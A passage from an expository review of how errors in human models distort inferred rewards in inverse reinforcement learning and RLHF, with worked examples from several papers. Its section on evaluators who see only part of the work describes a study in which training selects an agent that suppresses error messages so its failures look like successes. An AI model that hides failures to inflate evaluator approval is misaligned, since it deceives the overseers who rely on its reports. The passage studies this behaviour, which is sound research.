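The very high regrets came from cases where the human chose the best option available to them, but that option was the worst on the robot's list. Suppose a person who dislikes lava can choose only between a path that crosses 9 squares of it and one that crosses 10, and takes the first. The robot starts with equal odds on three hypotheses, that each square of lava is worth −1, 0 or +1. The table shows its beliefs after the choice, at β = 1, under three assumptions about which paths were available.

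| Lava squares on the paths the robot assumes | Dislikes lava | Doesn't care | Likes lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 (correct) | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| 2, 5, 9, 10 | 0.2% | 48% | 52% |
| 2, 5, 9 | under 0.1% | 25% | 75% |

In the last row, the robot thinks the person passed up two much safer paths to take the one with the most lava. In the paper's own example, the person's path was also the longest on the robot's list. The robot concluded that the person wanted to touch lava and to take as long as possible, when the person wanted neither.

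Freedman and colleagues suggest preferring a list that is too long to one that is too short. A longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the human chose, which limits how far the robot can move in the wrong direction. But the middle row shows that this helps only a little if the human couldn't reach the good options, and the peanut robot's list was also too long.

In another experiment, the simulated human took "goal" to mean the place where a path has to end, so they never considered a path that avoided the lava by not going to the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the human had considered that path and rejected it. This one wrong assumption led to a regret of 0.67.

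### The closed café

A person's beliefs also limit their choices. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who leaves home for a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer another reason for the trip, perhaps that they wanted a walk.

Suppose a learner sees someone set out for a closed café. It starts with even odds on "wants a drink" and "wants a walk", and assumes that people who know the facts act sensibly 95% of the time. Someone who wants a walk sets out with probability 0.95, while someone who wants a drink and knows the café is closed sets out with probability 0.05. If the learner assumes the person knew, it assigns a 95% probability to the person wanting a walk. If it assumes a 50% chance that the person didn't know, someone who wants a drink sets out half the time, and the probability that the person wanted a walk falls to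 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or 66%.

A learner can also underestimate what people know, which can make a sensible plan look irrational. A single action may have several explanations that imply different wants. Someone who takes a useless drug may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects.

Forgetting is harder to model than ignorance, because people forget some things and not others. A learner that watches someone repeatedly reset their passwords might infer that the person wants to reset them. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) makes some progress with a method that recovered the limits of an agent's memory from fewer than 100 observed steps in a simulated navigation task. The simulated agents forgot in the way the model assumed, but real people may not.

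### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI system on a reward fitted to people's comparisons of its behaviour. These people can be wrong about what the system did. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and the evaluators approved.

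*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers ignore the limits of what an evaluator can see. In its model, the evaluator sees a record of the work, forms beliefs about what happened, and makes Boltzmann-rational comparisons based on the expected reward under those beliefs. The learner is built on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns to score work by how good it looks to the evaluator, and training then maximises that score.

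They describe two ways for this to go wrong, each defined by comparing the trained system with one that follows a truly optimal policy.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the trained system's results by more on average, and the system looks better than the optimal one.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the trained system's results by less on average, but the system does worse than the optimal one. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

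In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes hidden failures more. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

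Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The evaluator values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 points. Hiding errors produces a visible success half the time and this log otherwise, so the evaluator values hiding errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 points, when it is really worth 3. The table compares this with a case where the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

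| Agent's policy after installing the drivers | True value, likely success | Apparent value, likely success | True value, unlikely success | Apparent value, unlikely success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try, and hide any errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When success is likely, training selects an agent that hides its errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. When success is unlikely, the agent should stop. But stopping looks suspicious, so training selects for overjustification, in which the agent attempts a nearly hopeless installation to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

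The first problem would go away if evaluators thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely, because hiding errors would then no longer look best. But when the chance of success is below a third, training never selects the agent that stops, however suspicious the evaluators are, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while hiding errors produces it only after a failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal, provided that the same events always produce the same record and the truly optimal policy doesn't also look best. The proof rests on an identity:

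apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained system has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the optimal one. So overestimation has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has gone down, which is overjustification. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

An obvious fix is to tell the learner what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases, including the two in the table. The ordinary learner never found the best policy, while the learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in every case except the one where success was likely and the agent hid its errors.

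That failure shows that a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each produces the same feedback as 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success without. An agent trained on the second reward function would suppress errors. Feedback can't rule out changes to the rewards that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every record they might see. The researchers call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. (One of the three successes also had some ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck.) They prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

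Their model gives the evaluator a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real person has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace this with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid. The evaluator's score is

score = Σ (how much of each feature the evaluator believes is there) × (value of that feature)

The true value uses the same formula with the amounts that are really there.

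In an example adapted from the paper, an evaluator scores four blocks of code. The evaluator values a security vulnerability at −8, a syntax error at −6, simplicity at 1 and validity at 5. Block D has a vulnerability that they don't notice.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −8 |
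| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything infers from blocks A and C that validity is worth 5. Since block D also scored 5 despite its vulnerability, the learner infers that vulnerabilities are harmless. A learner that is given the evaluator's actual beliefs has only zeros in the first column, so any value for vulnerabilities fits the scores, even a positive one. This learner has no reason to infer that vulnerabilities are harmless, but it can't infer that they are bad either.

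Block E has the same features as block D, but the evaluator notices the vulnerability this time and gives a score of −3. The learner that is given the evaluator's beliefs subtracts 5 from −3 and gets the right answer, −8. The other learner has two identical blocks with scores of 5 and −3, so its best fit uses their average, 1, and subtracting 5 gives −4.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of each possible piece of work can be written as a weighted sum of the feature lists the evaluator believed they saw. The evaluator can therefore miss a problem many times, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur. Knowledge about the values can also fill some gaps. For example, if we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, we need to measure only one of the two.

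All this still requires a model of what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré prove that a more general model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a very capable AI, with the AI's internal representations as the features. A second version of that AI, perhaps an earlier and less capable one, would stand in for the evaluator. The learner would fit a value to each feature using the second version's representation of the work, then apply those values to the first version's representation.

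The proposal is untested, and the researchers behind it call part of it speculative. The second version would have to miss what the evaluator misses, but a model told to think like a typical person may still represent the truth internally. The proposal also can't help with kinds of flaws that evaluators never notice, which may become more common as AI systems take on work that people can't check.

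### Nine days to write a paper

Plans create a similar problem, because the reward for an action may come long after the learner has drawn its conclusions. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for working and earns a reward R for finishing, and R shrinks very slightly each day she delays. She relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

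A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, because waiting only reduces the reward. So if Alice is rational and relaxes on the first day, R is too small to be worth the effort.

A hyperbolic discounter can care about the paper and still put it off. Suppose R is 2.5, the reward arrives the day after she does the work, and k = 1. Ignoring the small penalty for lateness, her options look like this each morning:

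Work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

Work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33

Starting the next day always looks better, so she waits, expecting to start then. On the last day the alternative is never finishing, which is worth 0, so she works. The same happens for any R between 2 and 3.

Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two learners, one day at a time. One modeled her as noisily rational and estimated both R and the amount of noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days, the noisily rational model assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean that Alice didn't care enough about the paper to do the work. The model that allowed for discounting never assigned this a high probability.

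When Alice did the work, the noisily rational model's estimate of R jumped back almost to its starting value. The model could explain eight days of relaxing followed by one of work only by treating her choices as mostly noise, so it learned almost nothing from them. But an assistant that acted on the model's estimate after six days might already have cancelled her reminders. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

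Hyperbolic discounting may not be the right account of Alice either. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting explains the impulsive side of procrastination but does not explain well which tasks people put off, why putting them off often feels bad, and when people finally start. In its model, people judge their own competence from how the work is going, and they avoid work that might lower their opinion of themselves. If Alice procrastinates for that reason, a learner that attributes her delay to impatience could still misjudge how much she values the paper.

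### Ninety-nine dull days

Suppose a learner watches someone spend 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A theory that accounts for the goal could predict all of them, but it makes more detailed predictions, and a few small errors about how the person pursues the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%.

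The same thing can happen in a Bayesian calculation. If the wrong theory gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, it gives the whole 100-day record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or 0.0037. If the right theory is slightly inaccurate and gives what the person does a probability of 0.94 each day, it gives the record a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 0.0021. The evidence then favours the wrong theory by nearly two to one, and the wrong theory's mistake would show only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

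Real behaviour may contain more clues. A student who reads to pass an exam concentrates on different pages from one who reads for pleasure, so a learner that models the goal correctly should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans think this argument is reasonable, but note that researchers wrongly expected language models with built-in grammatical structure to predict words better than models without it.

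The available data make long-term plans even harder to see. Companies have short records of many people, but few that follow one person for years. Snapshots can't show whether people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. Similarly, a two-point gain in the polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to a candidate, or 6% switched to them and 4% switched away. Even long online records may show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam or the job that followed.

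### Where the error goes

All these mistakes have the same cause. The learner is trained to predict what people do, and the data doesn't directly show what they want. If the human model leaves out a closed café or a deadline, the learner still has to account for the behaviour, and the reward function is usually the main thing it can adjust. So it mistakes the effect of the missing fact for a taste for walks or a dislike of writing.

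Designers can reduce the problem by letting the learner adjust more of the human model, as Evans and colleagues did with false beliefs and impatience. They can also focus on predicting the actions that depend most on the reward, as Steinhardt and Evans suggest. In the example of the 99 dull days, the learner would then give far more weight to what the person does when a shortcut appears.

A theory can accurately predict what someone will do in new situations and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, but most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more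 weight to choices people make after thinking hard, taking advice or trying out the options, since these may be closer to what they really value. But deciding how much reflection is enough requires another normative assumption.

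## Do small errors in the human model stay small?

Wrongly assuming that someone knew a café was closed, or ignoring their deadline, is a large modeling error. A careful designer could avoid such errors, but no model of a person will ever be perfect. If a nearly correct model can still produce badly wrong values, better psychology won't make reward inference reliable. But if the error in the values shrinks along with the error in the model, every improvement to the model is worthwhile.

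Hong and colleagues reached a mostly hopeful answer in 2022, but Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since proved mostly discouraging results. The two sets of theorems are compatible because they measure different things.

### Measuring the error in the model

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a human model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. In a single state this is

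KL = Σ π\*(a) × ln(π\*(a) / π̃(a))

where the sum runs over the actions, π\* is the person's true policy and π̃ is the policy the model predicts for someone with the same reward function. The divergence is 0 if the two policies agree. It is large if the person often does things that the model considers very unlikely.

Suppose tea is worth 1 point more than coffee to someone with β = 0.5, who therefore picks tea 62.2% of the time. A model with β = 1 predicts 73.1%. The divergence is

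0.622 × ln(0.622/0.731) + 0.378 × ln(0.378/0.269) = 0.028

For tasks with many states, the paper uses two versions of the divergence. The worst-case divergence is the largest value across all states and reward functions. The average divergence considers only the person's true reward function and weights each state by how often the person visits it.

### A tiny quirk in the wrong place

A theorem in the paper shows that small errors in the human model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as turning a dial. For any human model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose worst-case divergence from the model is below that tolerance but whose true reward parameters are far from the ones the learner infers. The recorded actions are even the most likely ones for that person to take.

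Suppose someone sets a heating dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and the learner has to infer whether they like it warm or cool. In the learner's model, the probability density at setting a is 2a for people who like it warm and 2(1 − a) for people who like it cool. The learner sees one setting, 0.7, where the densities are 1.4 and 0.6, so it infers that the person likes it warm.

Now suppose the person likes it cool, and that people who like it cool follow the model except that they are ten times as likely as it predicts to stop within a window 0.0001 wide around 0.7. Their density there is about 6, so a learner that accounted for this quirk would infer from a stop there that the person likes it cool. The divergence between the model and the truth is only about 0.0008, and a narrower window would make it smaller.

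The theorem's lower bound on the squared error in the reward parameters, half the largest squared distance between any two candidates, is slightly too strong. If the candidates run from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25, while half the largest squared distance is 0.5. The construction guarantees a squared error of only a quarter of the largest squared distance, but that is still huge for an almost perfect model.

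Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen much in practice. The quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded data, and such data are unusual. In the dial example, 0.7 is the person's most likely exact setting, but they stop inside the window only about once in 1,700 tries. A learner that recorded a few hundred settings would get mostly cool ones and reach the right answer.

### When the error has a limit

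The good news is a bound on the error averaged over the datasets the person might produce:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here θ\* is the true vector of reward parameters, θ̃ is the inferred one, and c is a positive constant. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

The bound requires the policies to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the parameters, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. So once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter increases, it keeps becoming less likely as that parameter increases further.

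With unlimited data, the reasoning is short. The learner chooses the parameters that give the person's actions the highest average log-probability. Because the graph bends by at least c, the true parameters score lower than the inferred ones by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². But no parameters can score higher than the person's true policy, which beats the model at the true parameters by exactly the average divergence. So (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² can't exceed the divergence. (The published proof takes a different route and averages one term over the wrong policy's actions, but this argument gives the same bound.)

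In the tea example, a learner that assumes β = 1 sees tea chosen 62.2% of the time and infers a gap of 0.5 points instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25. If it considers only gaps from −3 to 3, c is 0.045 and the theorem's bound on the squared error is about 1.2. If it considers gaps from −5 to 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the bound rises to 8.4. c falls because someone with a very strong preference almost always picks the same drink, so their choices hardly depend on the exact size of the gap. If the gap can be any size, there is no positive c and the theorem doesn't apply.

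More data won't remove this error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that the reward inferred using a wrong model may not be the person's actual reward.

The condition can also fail in a simple task. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises as θ increases. Similarly, someone who walks to the station may be going to the sea or to the mountains, and a learner that sees only the walk could be very wrong about which they like.

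### A bound of 720

To use the theorem, a designer needs some idea of the divergence. Hong and colleagues derive limits on it for two biases. If the person's true discount factor is γ\* and the model assumes γ̃, they give

average divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.90, this is

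2 × 4 × 1 × 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.10) = 720

This limit is too loose to be useful. A model in which people choose among the four actions at random would never have a divergence above ln 4, or 1.39. For the divergence to reach 720, a person would have to keep taking actions that have a probability of around 10⁻³¹³ under the model.

If the true discount factor is close to 0.99, the formula guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only when the two factors differ by less than about one part in eight million. A similar limit applies to people with false beliefs about what their actions do. It grows in proportion to the largest error in those beliefs and also with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

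So the theorem limits the error in principle, but it doesn't show that the error is small for any realistic bias. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### What happened in the experiments

The first experiments used three 8-by-4 grids with lava, a goal worth 3 points and a nearer stopping place worth 1. The learner was given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimated within a range of 1 to 4. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when they should have settled for the nearer place. Others discounted the future too steeply and did the reverse.

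In every grid, a small divergence between the model and the person led to a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The size of the bias predicted the error less well, because the same false belief about slipping changed behaviour much more in one grid than in the others, and the error was larger there too.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how the craft flew. The simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning the game.

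Finally, the researchers recorded ten people playing a simplified version. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all the recordings together and treated this copy as the true human policy. They then gave the learner models that mixed near-optimal play with the copy in different proportions. The closer the model was to the copy, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the pad.

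These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The learner had only one number to infer each time, which left little room for a strange answer. In the test with real players, the models also moved straight towards the truth as they improved. In practice, a designer who adds one bias to a model but leaves out three others may not get closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues' simulations offer some support, since roughly correct models of a bias often did better than the noisily rational model.

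### Which errors do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in the human model leave the inferred reward function as good as the true one. It uses two standards for "as good as": the weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

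In the introduction's notation, the learner chooses some R for which f(R) = g(R\*), where f is the assumed human model and g is the true one. The model f is robust to the error if every such R is equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* is. The definition also requires that any R the learner could choose would be equivalent to R\* if f were the true model, and that f can produce every behaviour that g can.

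The table shows which errors the three standard models tolerate. The third, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random at every step. It leads to the "soft" Q mentioned earlier.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None (the ranking is ambiguous even without errors) |
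| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can identify a person's favorite option and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose tea is worth 2 to a man, juice 1 and coffee 0, but he picks tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 20%, because the coffee machine is by the door. The learner will correctly infer that he likes tea best, but it will also infer that he prefers coffee to juice. If the tea runs out, a system that relies on these inferences will serve him coffee, the drink he likes least.

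The condition in that column is easier to violate than it looks, because even the two standard models of noise can give different answers about which action is best. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if they catch every connection. A traveller who expects to make mistakes may usually take the direct train, even if the other route would be better for someone who made no mistakes.

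The bonus for randomness can have a similar effect. Suppose one street has one café worth 1 point and another has four cafés worth 0.5 each. If the bonus has a weight of 1, a person who maximises causal entropy values the second street at 0.5 + ln 4 = 1.89 and chooses it 71% of the time. A learner that assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the best café is on the second street.

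None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition function, even in the weaker sense. In 2023, Skalse and Abate still presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. To check this, they needed a way to measure how different two reward functions are.

### A distance between reward functions

Hong and colleagues use the obvious measure, the distance between the two lists of numbers. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large when two reward functions agree about everything that matters, and tiny when they disagree completely.

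In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC, which removes the harmless differences first. It has three steps:

1. Consider all the reward functions that differ from the original only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Choose the one with the smallest numbers, meaning the smallest sum of squares.
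2. Divide it by its length (the square root of that sum), so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the ordinary distance between the results.

The answer is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For a single choice between drinks, step 1 subtracts the average.

| True values (tea, juice, coffee) | Inferred values | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
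|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 |

A distance of 0.5 is already a serious error. In this table it means getting the favourite right and swapping the other two. (The paper describes 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions, but by its own formula, two reward functions at right angles are 0.71 apart.)

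The STARC distance puts limits on regret. If it is small, switching to a policy that the inferred reward function prefers can lower the true reward by only a small share of the difference between the best and worst policies. If it is large, some such switch will lower the true reward a lot. Skalse and Abate reject two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, because they don't give guarantees this strong. EPIC can assign nearly its maximum distance to two reward functions that differ only in how they divide an action's reward among its outcomes.

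This distance makes it possible to state exactly which errors the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models tolerate. The inferred reward function always stays within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of theirs. A wrong β meets this condition because it only rescales the rewards.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that the expert's behaviour fits a reward near the true one, for example because the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal. It proves that the learned reward then transfers as well as the expert's behaviour allows, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. But there may be no nearby reward that explains the behaviour of someone with a systematic bias.

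### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

The 2024 paper shows that its authors had been too hopeful about the discount factor. Suppose a woman can go straight home or walk through the park. Entering the park is worth 1 point to her, and going home is worth 0 by either route. At β = 1, she chooses the park 73% of the time. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91.

The learner sets the value of going straight home to 0. It then infers that the reward for entering the park plus 0.91 times the reward for leaving it must equal 1, which is true of many pairs of rewards.

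| Reward for entering | Reward for leaving | Value of the park at 0.91 | Value of the park at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −8.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −181 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

All three rows fit her behaviour perfectly. But with her real discount factor, the last row implies that she should go straight home. If the learner had assumed a discount factor of 0.901, rewards ten times as large would produce the same reversal.

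Skalse and Abate prove that this problem occurs in every environment where actions make any difference, and for any two discount factors, however close. For all three standard models, it is impossible to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, because two reward functions can explain the same behaviour while ranking policies in almost opposite orders, like the first and last rows. Those two reward functions are nearly 1 apart, so no single answer can be much closer than 0.5 to both.

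The same limit applies if the learner is wrong about what the person thinks an action will do. In an example adapted from the paper, someone who steps right on a slippery floor is equally likely to move directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Stepping right averages 1 point under both, so a person who believes the floor is slippery will behave the same under either. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 point under the first function and −1 under the second.

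In the park example, a machine that plans with the same wrong discount factor, in the same place, will still choose the park with the rewards from any of the three rows. This is always true for Boltzmann-rational people, because the inferred values reproduce the person's own comparison of the actions. The inferred rewards become harmful when someone corrects the discount factor, moves the machine to a new environment, or reads the rewards as a description of what she values, which for the last row would mean that she hates entering parks.

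A further theorem shows that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the rewards can guarantee a small STARC distance when a person's behaviour may change in any small way. The counterexamples, though, are people who hardly care which option they get. If tea is worth 0.001 points more than coffee, a person with β = 1 picks tea 50.025% of the time, and a tiny change in behaviour is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The STARC distance is then 1, because step 2 removes the scale, but a person served the wrong drink loses only 0.001 points.

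Skalse and Abate point out that requiring larger rewards doesn't solve this, because large rewards can cancel out through potential shaping and leave only a tiny real preference. But getting that preference backwards still does very little harm. The results about discount factors and transitions are more worrying, because they also apply to people with strong preferences.

### Why the theories disagree

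Much of the disagreement comes from how many reward functions the learner considers. Hong and colleagues assume a reward function with a fixed list of parameters, and their experiments use only one parameter. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any number for each combination of state, action and next state. In the park example, a learner given the fact that leaving the park is worth nothing infers the right answer despite its wrong discount factor. If it is given only that each reward is between −10 and 10, the error of 0.01 can change the value it infers for the park by at most 0.1.

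Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards can remove the counterexamples. They give the example of a task in which only one transition gives any reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But a restriction helps only if the person's true reward function satisfies it.

Small errors can also build up in a restricted family. Suppose the only unknown is the value of a distant goal, which is really 3. The person's discount factor is 0.97, but the learner assumes it is 0.98. The learner will infer the following values from the person's choices between the goal and a nearby reward.

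| Steps to the goal | Inferred value of the goal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 |
| 50 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.08 |

The error is smooth and predictable, as Hong and colleagues would expect. But over 100 steps, it removes nearly two-thirds of the goal's value.

The theories also differ in which cases they cover. The stability theorem averages over datasets and considers only the person's true reward function. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function, so a single counterexample breaks it. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis and describe how to weaken the requirement to cover only a set of likely reward functions. A learner that prefers small rewards would never assign −181 and 200 to a walk in the park, but large rewards that nearly cancel are sometimes plausible. Someone deciding whether to train as a doctor weighs years of hard work against decades of benefit,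 and a small change in the discount factor can change the decision.

The theories measure success differently. Hong and colleagues limit the error in the reward parameters, but a new environment can magnify that error. The STARC distance limits how much worse the resulting behaviour can be, but only for a given transition function and discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that changing the starting point is always safe, but changing the transition function or discount factor may not be.

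### Which setting real uses resemble

In some practical uses, small errors in the human model will probably stay small. An engineer who wants a robot arm to balance speed against distance from a person has two or three meaningful parameters, a known workspace and plenty of demonstrations. A slightly wrong human model will probably lead to slightly wrong weights, and improving the model will improve them. The engineer can also test the result where the robot will work.

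Learning what people value in general is closer to the setting of Skalse and Abate. Nobody has a short list of features known to contain everything a person cares about, so designers tend to use flexible reward functions such as neural networks. The stability theorem doesn't cover these because it assumes strong log-concavity, which rules out two different sets of parameters fitting the data equally well. This can happen with a neural network, because swapping two of its internal units changes its parameters but not its output.

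The errors that do the most damage in the theory are also common in practice. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so a designer can't expect to get the discount factor right to within 0.01. People's beliefs about what their actions will do are at least as hard to estimate. The worst cases in the theorems are unlikely to describe a typical person, though. Nobody has measured how often something close to them occurs with real people and flexible reward functions. Until someone does, a designer can expect a better human model to help, but can't infer from a small error in the model that the learned values are nearly right.

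## The same assumption in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a large neural network as its reward function, which is the kind of flexible reward function that worries Skalse and Abate. It pairs this with the simplest human model in use, Boltzmann rationality, usually with β fixed at 1. The annotators who compare a language model's answers depart from this human model in several ways. They may have no real preference, disagree with each other, compare something other than what the human model assumes, or favour answers that please them. They may also misjudge work that they can see only in part, as Lang and colleagues showed.

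### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score, r. Finally, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

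When a person chooses between two answers, the Boltzmann formula is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The training loss for each comparison is −ln P(the annotator's choice), so minimising the total loss is maximum likelihood estimation.

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, which means it predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 when an annotator chooses A and 1.31 when an annotator chooses B. Each choice of A produces a gradient of size 0.27 that widens the gap in scores, and each choice of B produces a gradient of size 0.73 that narrows it. These gradients cancel on average when annotators choose A 73% of the time.

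In the last stage, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty, τ times the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. This keeps the language model from drifting too far in pursuit of a flawed reward. The ideal solution is another exponential formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / τ)

If A and B started out equally likely and A scores one point more, the new model is 7 times as likely to produce A as B at τ = 0.5, and 22,000 times as likely at τ = 0.1. The model can therefore produce A rather than B almost every time, even though annotators prefer A only 73% of the time.

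Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but keeps the human model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. Rearranging the last formula gives

r = τ × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still assumes that annotators are Boltzmann-rational, so everything below about the Bradley–Terry model also applies to DPO.

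### Choices with no preference behind them

An annotator has to answer even when they don't care. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people give opinions they don't hold, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such responses in two datasets where people give scores out of 100. Annotators score a chatbot's answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms.

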